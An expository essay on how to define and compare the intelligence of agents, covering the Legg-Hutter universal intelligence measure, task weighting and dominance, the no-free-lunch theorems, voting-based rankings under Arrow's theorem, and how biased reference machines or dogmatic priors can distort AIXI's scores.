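# Measuring intelligence relative to a set of tasks and a fixed interface

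## What has to be specified before two agents can be compared

Agent foundations is the theoretical study of decision-making systems, whether people, animals or computer programs. In this field, an agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what it has observed so far. In most formal treatments, calling one agent more intelligent than another means claiming that it achieves higher scores. Scores depend on the tasks the agents attempt, the channels through which they perceive and act, and the physical machinery that carries out their thinking. A claim that omits any of these is incomplete, and people who seem to disagree about it may be comparing different things.

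A reader's questions can reveal these omissions, as happened on LessWrong, a discussion forum for rationality and artificial intelligence. In November 2024 Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, posted *Heresies in the Shadow of the Sequences*, a list of contrarian claims that he deliberately left without full arguments. He claimed that the source code of "the most intelligent agent that runs on some fixed hardware" would look like random noise. A commenter asked what "most intelligent agent" meant, whether one also had to name a fixed set of tasks, and whether fixing the hardware also fixed the input and output channels.

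Wyeth suggested "Legg-Hutter intelligence", the measure proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. He was unsure how much the choice of goal mattered. A designer could put the goal in a separate module and build the rest of the agent to pursue whatever that module contained, though this might require a somewhat larger computer for the same performance. He granted that a program can be remarkably good at chess and at nothing else, but he did not mean that kind of program. He agreed that the channels should be fixed along with the hardware.

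The commenter then accepted the claim, provided that the computing budget is not tiny relative to the size of the channels and the goal is not trivial. The commenter still found it odd that the set of environments should depend on a property of the hardware. It does, because specifying an environment requires specifying the actions it accepts and the observations it returns. If those belong to the hardware, changing the hardware also changes the set of tasks.

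A comparison of two agents has to specify three things: the tasks, the interface (the actions an agent can send and the observations it can receive) and the hardware. Psychologists dealt with the first two long before anyone wanted to rank computer programs. Alfred Binet's 1905 intelligence test consisted of 30 short tasks, such as counting coins and comparing weights. David Wechsler later objected that these tasks relied too heavily on verbal skill, which put deaf people and people tested in a second language at a disadvantage. His objection concerns both the choice of tasks and the way they are presented. The same problem arises in animal research. Legg and Hutter note that rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses, so an experimenter who uses only lights may underrate them. Hardware hardly came up in this work because people and animals can't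 switch brains, but a program can run on different computers, so a comparison of programs has to specify the computer.

### Agents, environments and scores

Legg and Hutter describe the interaction in a form that researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of learning from reward, had long used. The agent sends an action, a symbol from a finite set. The environment returns an observation and a reward, where the reward is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. The two take turns, with the environment going first, and so produce a history

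o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ …

in which o stands for observations, r for rewards and a for actions. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing: for every possible history it gives the probability of each next action. The environment is a rule of the same kind, which gives the probability of each next observation and reward. Neither definition mentions what goes on inside. A person pressing buttons on a keyboard has a policy in this sense, and so does a thermostat.

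The reward signal is included because an examiner cannot rely on language to convey the goal. One can tell a person the goal, but explaining it to a dog does little, and many machines would not understand either. Animal trainers use treats instead, and Legg and Hutter use numerical rewards in the same way. They acknowledge that this makes it hard to separate working out what the task is from solving it, so a low score may reflect a failure at either.

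Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up before the coins settle. A correct guess wins both coins, for a reward of one dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The guess is the action, and the state of the coins once they settle is the observation. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is to guess 1 in every round.

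An expected score is the average reward that a policy would earn over all the ways chance might fall out. It belongs to a policy and an environment together, as becomes clear if someone replaces the fair coins with a pair that each land heads 80% of the time:

| Policy | Expected reward per round, fair coins | Expected reward per round, coins with 80% heads |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | $0.25 | $0.04 |
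| Always guess 1 | $0.50 | $0.32 |
| Always guess 2 | $0.25 | $0.64 |
| Guess at random | $0.33 | $0.33 |

The policy that is best for fair coins does worse than random guessing on the biased ones. After enough rounds, a player who counts the results and guesses whichever has come up most often will do about as well as the best fixed guess in either column. Legg and Hutter want a measure of intelligence to reward this sort of behaviour, since the player does not know in advance which coins will be used.

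"After enough rounds" doesn't specify how many rounds to count. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second 36. The totals are equal at round 640, and the explorer leads from then on. To say which agent is better, we have to specify how long the game lasts or how much a late reward counts relative to an early one. Legg and Hutter see the same issue in the old question of whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns fast and the adult already knows a great deal, so the answer depends on how soon the task has to be done.

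One common remedy is to discount, that is, to multiply each reward by a factor that shrinks with delay. At a discount factor of 0.95 per round, a reward of 0.7 that lies ten rounds ahead counts as about 0.42, and an agent maximising the discounted total will hardly plan beyond 20 rounds. Legg and Hutter reject this for a general definition, because for any such horizon there are tasks that need a longer one. (Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe and too little for chess.) They require instead that the rewards in any one environment never add up to more than 1. The expected score of a policy π in an environment μ is then just the expected total:

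V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

This moves the choice into the environment without removing it. The Two Coins Game would comply if a correct guess were worth ½ in the first round, ¼ in the second, ⅛ in the third and so on. Always guessing 1 against fair coins would then have an expected score of exactly ½. But half of the total reward would depend on the first guess, and a player who needs ten rounds to notice a bias would have less than a thousandth of the total left to win. Slower decay would leave that player much more. A task here therefore means an environment together with the rule for scoring what the agent does in it.

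The interface can also determine the score, even if the player reasons as well as before. Suppose the player's keypad has lost the key for 1. Against fair coins, no policy can then earn more than 25 cents a round on average. Or suppose the player never sees the coins and learns only whether the guess was right. To find out how often two heads come up, the player must now spend rounds guessing 2, which earns less than guessing 1 if the coins turn out to be fair.

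### Policy, program and machine

A policy is a mapping from histories to actions. The mapping itself takes no time or memory, but something physical has to compute it. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes three layers: the agent function, which is the mapping itself; the program, which takes in one observation at a time, updates an internal state and produces the actions; and the architecture, which is the machine that runs the program and connects it to the environment.

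Different programs can implement the same policy. For example, suppose a player guesses the most frequent result so far, and guesses 1 when there is a tie. One program could store every past toss and recount them all before each guess, while another could keep three running totals. Given unlimited time, both programs return the same guess for every history, so they implement the same policy.

On a real machine, the two programs behave differently. If the coins settle within a second, the first program will eventually still be counting when they do, and it will make no guess. Russell and Subramanian allow for this by letting an agent function return a null action while the program is still working. On a slow computer, the first program therefore implements a worse policy than the intended one. The second program needs so little time and memory that the same computer could run it for far longer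 without trouble. In the extreme case of chess, Russell and Subramanian observe that a program that searched every continuation would choose the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

These distinctions give Wyeth's phrase a fairly exact meaning. Each machine can run only certain programs. Once the machine, the tasks and the weight of each task are fixed, the most intelligent agent on that hardware is the program with the highest expected score, or any of them if several tie. If no machine is specified, nothing limits the candidates, and a program that would need longer than the age of the universe to make its first move is compared on equal terms with one that answers at once. Wyeth's reply about the channels also makes sense under Russell and Subramanian's definition of the architecture, in which the same component runs the program and links it to the environment. Still, the channels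 and the computing hardware can vary separately. For example, an engineer can add a camera to a computer without changing its processor or memory.

Legg and Hutter's measure weights environments by their simplicity, so it needs a definition of "simple". A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other when given a suitable program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine, the reference machine, print that string. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A trillion bits from repeated coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a trillion, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. At any given length,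 fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The complexity of an environment can be defined in the same way, and the Two Coins Game is simple because a few lines of code specify its probabilities. Switching to another reference machine changes all these lengths by at most a constant, the length of a program with which the new machine can imitate the old. Legg and Hutter expect that constant to be small for reasonable machines. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so in practice one can only approximate it.

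### The informal definition

Before turning to the mathematics, Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists, including Binet and Wechsler, and looked for what they had in common. Nearly all the definitions describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. Most tie intelligence to success at some goal, and many stress learning and adaptation, which implies that the individual does not fully know the situation beforehand. From these common features, Legg and Hutter drew their working definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

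The definition does not list any mental abilities. Reasoning, planning and memory count only so far as they help an agent succeed, and an agent that succeeded by means no human has would count just as much. This makes the definition usable for machines and animals as well as people. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still discusses it as one of the main candidates.

The wording does not specify which environments belong to the range, or whether success in one counts as much as success in another. Other descriptions of high intelligence have the same gap. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, describes artificial superintelligence as exceeding what human collectives can do "across a very broad spectrum of tasks". A footnote adds that the interfaces through which AI systems act on the world will also matter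 greatly, but leaves that subject aside.

Such vagueness is tolerable, and perhaps even useful, in an informal definition, but a formula has to assign a number to every environment. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that this assumes performances in different environments can be compared and added together. The assumption looks harmless in the Two Coins Game because every version pays in dollars, but a game of chess and a walk through a maze have no common unit until somebody assigns one. Legg and Hutter's cap of 1 on the total reward puts both on the same scale, but whoever writes the environment still decides how much of that 1 a draw at chess is worth.

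## Why a ranking of agents depends on how tasks are weighted

Two agents can be ranked without weights if one dominates the other, meaning that it scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Checking for dominance only involves comparing the two agents' scores on each task, so it doesn't require deciding how much a maze counts relative to a game of chess.

Suppose three agents attempt chess, translation and maze-solving, with scores from 0 to 1. One is a chess engine that can do nothing else, and the other two are generalists:

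| Agent | Chess | Translation | Mazes | Average, equal weights | Average, chess at 0.6 and the others at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Generalist | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weaker generalist | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The generalist dominates the weaker generalist because it is 0.1 ahead on every task. Dominance leaves the other two pairs unranked, since the engine beats both generalists at chess and loses to both at everything else. Adding tasks tends to leave more pairs unranked, because a single exception is enough to break dominance. If two agents were equally likely to come out ahead on each task, independently of the others, one would dominate the other with probability 1/4 on three tasks and 1/512 on ten. Dominance is more common than that in practice, because agents that score well on one task tend to score well on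 others.

Ranking the engine against the generalist therefore requires weights. Let chess have weight w, and split the rest equally between translation and mazes. The engine's average is w, and the generalist's is

0.4w + 0.7(1 − w)/2 + 0.6(1 − w)/2 = 0.65 − 0.25w

The engine scores higher than the generalist when w > 0.65 − 0.25w, that is, when w > 0.52, and higher than the weaker generalist when w > 0.44. The engine therefore ranks last if chess has a weight below 0.44, second if the weight is between 0.44 and 0.52, and first if it is above 0.52. The generalist scores 0.1 more than the weaker one at every weight. In general, one agent dominates another exactly when it scores higher under every choice of positive weights.

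### Scales and averages

A weight's effect depends on the scale used to score the task. Marking chess out of 3 instead of 1 is equivalent to tripling its weight. The engine's total rises to 3.0 and the generalist's to 2.5, so the engine wins even though the weights are nominally equal.

Fixing both ends of the scale still leaves a choice of how to score results in between, and that choice can change the ranking. Suppose the scores are success rates, so that the generalist solves 60% of mazes. A stricter examiner might give credit only for two successes in a row, which squares every score if the attempts are independent. The engine keeps its 1.0, 0 and 0, while the generalist drops to 0.16, 0.49 and 0.36. The engine now overtakes the generalist at a chess weight of 0.34 instead of 0.52. With chess at 0.4, the generalist wins by 0.55 to 0.40 under the original scoring but loses by 0.32 to 0.40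 under the stricter one. Squaring doesn't change the order of the agents on any task, so dominance is unaffected.

The examiner could also use a geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Marking chess out of 3 then doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies every agent's result by the same factor. But a zero on any task makes the whole result zero, so the engine gets 0 and the generalist about 0.40 even when chess has 99% of the weight. If the engine had scored 0.01 on both translation and mazes, perhaps through lucky guesses, it would win once chess had more than 82% of the weight. Under the ordinary average, those scores would change the chess weight it needs to win by less than half a percentage point.

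Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, consider a scoring function with this sort of penalty for incompetence. They argue that any such function is arbitrary, because if Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. This argument is strong against precise scores but weaker against rankings, because models that give different scores may still rank the same agent first. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, are more sceptical. They hold that intelligence is particular to tasks, and that comparing agents adapted to different niches is difficult at best and may be incoherent. On their view, scores on individual tasks may be informative,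 but averages across tasks are suspect.

### Equal weight on everything

Even when all tasks are weighted equally, the ranking depends on what counts as one task. With three equally weighted tasks, the generalist leads the engine by 0.57 to 0.33. Suppose the examiner instead lists blitz, rapid, classical and correspondence chess separately, and each agent does as well at all four as it did at chess before. Chess now makes up four of the six tasks, so it gets two-thirds of the total weight, and the engine leads by 0.67 to 0.48.

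We cannot rank algorithms by giving equal weight to every possible environment, with each described in full detail and none grouped together. David Wolpert showed this for learning algorithms in 1996, and he and William Macready showed it for search algorithms in 1997. Computer scientists call these results the no-free-lunch theorems.

The idea already appears in a very small case. Let an environment be a string of two bits. The agent sees the first bit, predicts the second and scores 1 if it is right. There are four strings and four possible rules:

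| Rule | Strings on which it is right | Score, equal weights | Score, weights of 0.4 on 00 and 11 and 0.1 on 01 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 0 | 00, 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always predict 1 | 01, 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repeat the first bit | 00, 11 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Flip the first bit | 01, 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Every rule is right on two strings. For each possible first bit, the rule makes one prediction, which matches exactly one of the two strings that begin with that bit.

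Longer sequences work the same way. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts on each of three mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules. Every rule is right on all three days in one history, on two days in three histories, on one day in three histories and on no days in one. We can work out the history from a rule and its pattern of hits and misses, such as hit, miss, hit. The rule's first prediction was a hit, so we know how the oatmeal tasted on the first day. That determines the rule's second prediction, which was a miss, so we also know how it tasted on the second day, and the third day follows in the same way. Each pattern therefore fits exactly one history, so every rule produces each of the eight patterns once.

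Wolpert's 1996 theorem is about learning from examples. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's version, bowls of oatmeal are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tasted six kinds and has to classify the other two. Those two could turn out in four ways, all consistent with what the learner has tasted. Whatever it predicts, it is right about both kinds in one case, about one kind in two cases and about neither in one. Its average accuracy over the four cases is therefore 1/2, however it used the data.

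This result relies on three conditions. Every way the world could be must have equal weight. Only unseen cases may count towards the score, since a learner that remembers the six bowls will beat a forgetful one at classifying them again. And each prediction must count as either right or wrong, because the theorem can fail for other measures of error.

The 1997 theorem is about algorithms that search for a low or high value of an unknown function by evaluating it at one point after another. Suppose every function from a finite set of points to a finite set of values has equal weight. Then, whatever the algorithm has found so far, the value at an unvisited point is equally likely to be any of the possible values. The choice of where to look next therefore doesn't affect average performance, provided that performance depends only on the values found and repeat visits don't count. In *What is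 important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) gives the example of a program that looks for low values by moving downhill, which on average does no better than one that moves uphill.

All search algorithms can also tie on a set that leaves out some conceivable functions. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition for a finite set. The algorithms tie if and only if the functions are equally likely and the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling a function's values among the points always gives another function in the set. Suppose one of three boxes contains a coin, and each box is equally likely to hold it. Shuffling the contents gives another case of the same kind, and finding the coin takes two openings on average, whatever the order. A set of smooth hills is not closed under permutation,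 because shuffling the heights destroys the slopes. Igel and Toussaint think that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

The same reasoning applies to agents that act for rewards. Suppose each round pays 0 or 1, and every way of assigning payments to sequences of actions has equal weight. The next payment is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the agent does, so the engine, both generalists and a program that acts at random all average 1/2 per round. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates this for classifiers with performance curves drawn over all possible distributions. The curve of a general-purpose classifier has the same area under it as any other. A dominant agent would have a higher average, so no agent dominates another across all these environments, and the weaker generalist must do better than the stronger one in some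 of them.

### The reply that the world is not uniform

The usual reply is that environments do not all have equal weight in the real world. If 00 and 11 each have weight 0.4 and 01 and 10 each have weight 0.1, as in a world where things tend to stay as they are, "repeat" scores 0.8 and "flip" scores 0.2.

There is a good case that equal weights are a strong and rather strange assumption. Under equal weights, the first bit gives no information about the second. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that using the uniform distribution amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) notes that this distribution puts the vast majority of the weight on functions that are random or nearly so. This happens for the same reason that most long strings have high Kolmogorov complexity.

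Wolpert agrees that nobody has to believe in equal weights, but he denies that rejecting them tells us which algorithm to use. An algorithm's expected score is a sum over all problems f,

expected score = Σ P(f) × (score on f)

where P(f) is the weight of f. This is the same kind of weighted average that ranked the engine and the generalist. An algorithm does well if its strengths lie where P(f) is large, and knowing that the weights are unequal doesn't tell us where that is. If 01 and 10 had weights of 0.4 each and 00 and 11 had 0.1, "flip" would win by 0.8 to 0.2. Wolpert also proves a version of the theorem that compares algorithms over all possible weightings. An algorithm that does better than another on some weightings must do correspondingly worse on the rest.

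Wolpert's main example is cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. A scientist holds back part of the data, tests each method on it and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation follows the same steps but keeps the method that makes the most errors. The two procedures do equally well on new cases when averaged over all problems. Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation, but he says that nobody has formalised the assumption about the world that would justify avoiding it.

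So on this reply, ranking agents is defensible, but every ranking depends on an assumption about which environments are likely or important. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this and still think that some algorithms are better than others. Many standard learning methods take two inputs, the data and a model that expresses the user's assumptions about the problem. It is reasonable to expect such a method to do as well as possible relative to the model it receives, and by that standard cross-validation is better than its opposite. Agents can be compared in the same way, by judging whether one beats another on a given set of tasks with given weights.

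A more ambitious option is to look for one weighting that suits almost any purpose. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* proposes giving equal weight to the computer programs that generate functions, instead of to the functions themselves. This favours functions with some structure. Wolpert objects that such arguments just assume a particular weighting and then show that some algorithms do better under it. He is right about that, though some assumptions are much easier to defend than others.

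### Environments as voters

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, compares agents by a vote instead of adding up their scores. The agents are the candidates and the environments are the voters. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, and a lead of 10,000 counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. Alexander's reason is that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 gives an equivalent environment. In the three-agent example, both generalists beat the engine by two votes to one, and the stronger generalist beats the weaker one by three to none. But the result still depends on what counts as one task. With four kinds of chess on the list, the engine would beat either generalist by four votes to two.

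Majority voting across tasks can also fail to produce a consistent ranking. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats the tasks in AI benchmarks as voters and gives an example with nine tasks and three models. Four tasks rank the models in the order A, B, C, three in the order B, C, A, and two in the order C, A, B. A beats B on six tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five, so the majority results form a cycle.

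Some benchmarks avoid circular rankings by counting how often each model beats any of the others. Here A and B tie with 10 wins each, and C has 7. Now suppose a fourth model, D, is added, and it loses to B on all nine tasks but to A on only six. B then leads A by 19 wins to 16, even though A, B and C are in the same order as before on every task.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that some trouble of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose there are at least three candidates and a finite number of voters, at least two, and we want a rule that turns any combination of their rankings into one overall ranking. We might ask for two things:

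- **Unanimity:** if every voter puts A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- **Independence:** the overall order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B.

By Arrow's theorem, any rule with both properties is a dictatorship, in which one voter's preferences always prevail. For agents, unanimity is close to dominance, and a dictatorship would mean ranking them by a single environment. Alexander shows why a single environment is not enough when agents and environments are deterministic. For any agent, there is another that ignores everything it observes, plays back the first agent's actions in that environment and earns the same reward.

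Zhang and Hardt found that rankings by average score can also be unstable, although Arrow's theorem does not apply to them. They studied seven benchmarks that use such rankings and calculated what would happen if random labels replaced some of the correct ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on a task without changing their order, which has the same effect as lowering the task's weight. Zhang and Hardt searched for the amounts of noise that would change the overall ranking most. In OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six quite different tasks, 54% of the pairs of models changed places. When every task had to keep at least half of its original labels, so that no weight could fall by more than half, 13% still did. In GLUE, a set of more similar language tasks, the figure was 11% even with much more noise allowed. Across the benchmarks, instability rose with disagreement between tasks, with a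 correlation of 0.96. This makes sense, because when tasks rank models in much the same order, changing their weights has little effect on the overall ranking.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) argues that voting often works in practice. Arrow's theorem is about rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, and real combinations may be more orderly. For example, a majority vote among an odd number of voters gives a consistent ranking if their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be arranged in a line so that, moving away from a voter's favourite in either direction, the voter likes each candidate less than the one before.

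Gordienko and colleagues tested this on language models that had answered exam questions in 57 subjects, using measurements such as accuracy and running time as the voters. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. It did so in every case with three measures of accuracy, but in only 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a sensible ranking in any particular case, but each case has to be checked. Majority voting is most likely to fail when the voters measure different things, as they would in a test of general intelligence.

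Alexander instead relies on the fact that Arrow's theorem applies only to a finite number of voters, while there are infinitely many possible environments. Building on work by Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann, he starts from a list of "winning" sets of environments. One agent is more intelligent than another if the environments in which it earns more form a winning set. The list must be an ultrafilter, which means it meets four conditions. The empty set is not winning. Adding environments to a winning set leaves it winning. The overlap of two winning sets is winning. And for any set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others is winning. The condition about overlaps prevents circular rankings. If A beats B on one winning set and B beats C on another, then A beats C at least where the two sets overlap, and that overlap is also winning.

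With finitely many environments, this always leads back to a dictatorship. If we split a winning set in two, one of the parts must be winning, so repeated splitting eventually leaves a single environment. With infinitely many environments the splitting may never end, so there are ultrafilters without a dictator. Under these ultrafilters, no finite set of environments is winning, so an agent gains nothing by excelling at any finite number of tasks. Observations are numbers in Alexander's setting, and either the environments whose first observation is even form a winning set or the remaining ones do. Results in the other group then make no difference to the ranking. Logicians have proved that these ultrafilters exist but that nobody can give a concrete example of one.

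This method still requires a choice of tasks and weights, made by choosing a list of environments and an ultrafilter. Alexander calls the two together an electorate. If the environments are all games against different chess programs, the electorate compares agents on chess alone. Two electorates can rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders, and Alexander suggests that they may measure different types of intelligence.

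## Weighting every computable environment by simplicity

Alexander leaves the choice of electorate to the user. Legg and Hutter had earlier tried to make one choice for everybody with their simplicity-weighted average. They define the intelligence of a policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward, as before. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, so an environment whose shortest program has 10 bits has a weight of 1/1024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

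The weights add up to at most 1, because Legg and Hutter use a reference machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another. If someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of producing a particular n-bit program is 2^(−n). No series of tosses can produce two different programs, so these chances can't add up to more than 1. Υ therefore also lies between 0 and 1.

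### Why these environments and these weights

Legg and Hutter want the widest reasonable range of environments, but they include only computable ones for two reasons. Most conceivable environments have no finite description, so nobody could use them to test an agent on a computer. Most also have so little structure that an agent would have nothing to learn. Only an environment's probabilities have to be computable, so its behavior can still be random. Legg and Hutter add that no known law of physics, including those of quantum theory, is incomputable in this sense.

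The cap on total reward serves the same purpose as a discount factor, but critics found it unrealistic because the universe does not limit how much reward an agent can receive. Legg and Hutter reply that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system, similar to Wyeth's goal module, that applies the cap. They make the goal system part of the environment for simplicity.

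The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, an intelligence test might ask for the number that follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct because its rule is simpler. If simple environments have more weight, agents that prefer simple explanations will score higher on average.

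More intelligent agents won't score higher in every environment. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one by one and asks "Yes or No?" The player receives the note for a yes and loses it for a no. After a dozen rounds any sensible player says yes, but in the 13th round the man shoots anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive. The same game without the shooting has a shorter description and so more weight, which favours the sensible player.

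The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An environment with intricate rules that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but very easy. Still, Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, objects that simplicity is a virtue in answers, but the programs here serve as questions, and since longer programs pose harder questions, they should arguably count for more. He concedes that the weights must eventually shrink, because infinitely many of them have to add up to a finite total. A finite number of environments therefore determines all but a tiny part of every agent's score, and lucky actions early in simple environments can outweigh great skill in difficult ones.

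### The agent with the highest score

Legg and Hutter check their formula against some simple agents. One that acts at random scores low. One that records how much reward each action has brought after each observation scores higher than both the random agent and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which gets little reward outside chess. But it fails in an environment that rewards an action only if it differs from the previous one, because its records don't include its own last action. An agent with longer records can handle this. In another environment, resting at the bottom of a playground slide brings a small reward each round, while climbing brings none but leads to a much larger reward on the way down. Only an agent that plans two rounds ahead will climb on purpose. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information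 from human senses.

AIXI, an agent that Hutter defined in 2000, gets the highest score. We can treat the sum as a single game in which chance picks a computable environment μ with probability 2^(−K(μ)) and the agent plays in it without knowing which one it is. With any leftover probability, the agent gets no reward. The agent's expected reward in this game is Υ(π). The combined environment is called the universal mixture, written ξ, and AIXI is an optimal policy for it. After each round, AIXI raises the weight of the environments that gave a high probability to what has happened and lowers the weight of the others. It then calculates each action's expected future reward, assuming it continues to choose as well as possible, and takes the action with the highest value.

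Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because both depend on K, which no program can compute. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) showed that even a program that can revise its answers any number of times cannot always settle on AIXI's actions. Such a program can, however, settle on the actions of a policy whose expected reward is as close to AIXI's as we like.

### Rigging the reference machine

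Legg and Hutter describe their measure as objective and free of bias towards any culture or species, since it relies only on computation. It also avoids the no-free-lunch theorems, which apply only when all environments have equal weight. But Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple.

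Hibbard showed how much an unrestricted choice of machine can matter. For any environment, such as a game of chess, one can build a machine on which the one-bit program "1" specifies that environment. If a program starts with between one and nine 0s followed by a 1, the machine runs forever and produces nothing. If it starts with ten 0s, the machine runs the rest as an ordinary universal machine would. This machine is still universal, because it can run any program with ten 0s added to the front. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have a weight of less than 0.001. The chess engine from the earlier example would score at least 0.5, and the generalist, which scores 0.4 at chess, would score at most 0.201.

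Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, applied similar constructions to AIXI. Their definitions differ slightly from the original ones. They discount rewards explicitly, so a policy's score in any environment is a weighted average of rewards between 0 and 1. They also allow more environments, including ones that may end, and this wider class contains the mixture ξ. They define a universal prior as one that gives every environment in the class a positive weight, with weights that sum to at most 1. The weighting 2^(−K(μ)) is one of many such priors.

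This definition allows a lot of bias. Suppose we multiply all the weights in a universal prior by 0.1 and add 0.9 to the weight of one favoured environment. Every environment still has a positive weight and the total is still at most 1, so the result is also a universal prior.

Leike and Hutter use this freedom to construct what they call a dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy π, such as doing nothing. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does what π would do. The first time the agent does anything else, ν pays 0, and it continues to pay 0 forever. This environment belongs to the class, because ξ does and a program can check each action against π. Now mix the two, with ε standing for a small positive number:

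ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Consider an agent that is optimal for ξ′ and has followed π so far. Everything it has observed was equally probable under ν and ξ, so the observations are not evidence for one over the other. The two still have relative weights of 1 to ε. Let v be the reward that the agent can expect under ξ if it continues with π. Its options are then worth the following:

| Next action | Value under ν, weight 1/(1 + ε) | Value under ξ, weight ε/(1 + ε) | Overall value |
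|---|---|---|---|
| What π would do, continuing with π | v | v | v |
| Anything else | 0 | At most 1 | At most ε/(1 + ε) |

Following π is the only optimal choice whenever v is greater than ε. With ε = 0.01, departing from π is worth at most 0.0099, so the agent keeps following π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It never finds out whether the punishment is real, because it would have to depart from π to test it.

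Such an agent can perform very badly. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π will earn an average of 1/3 per round, while random guessing would earn 1/2. Given several slot machines, AIXI can play only one of them for its whole lifetime, provided that machine pays something on average. Leike and Hutter note that bit prediction is an exception when the agent cares only about the next reward, since Hutter had already proved that AIXI succeeds in that case.

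### What this does to the measure

A suitable dogmatic prior can bring AIXI's score as close as we like to that of any computable policy π, in every environment. Because of discounting, rewards after some round k make almost no difference to the score. Only finitely many histories are possible before then, so Leike and Hutter can choose an ε smaller than the expected reward after each of them.

They derive three results about Legg-Hutter intelligence:

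- **AIXI can score near the minimum.** The lowest possible score belongs to an agent that does its best to minimise reward. Some computable policy comes arbitrarily close to that score, because a program can store the minimiser's first k responses in a table and do anything it likes afterwards. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for this policy scores almost as badly.
- **The same can happen to any given AIXI if the measure changes instead.** Take an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If this environment has 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.
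- **Any computable policy can score near the maximum.** For any margin, some universal prior puts the policy within that margin of the highest possible score. This holds even for a policy that does nothing.

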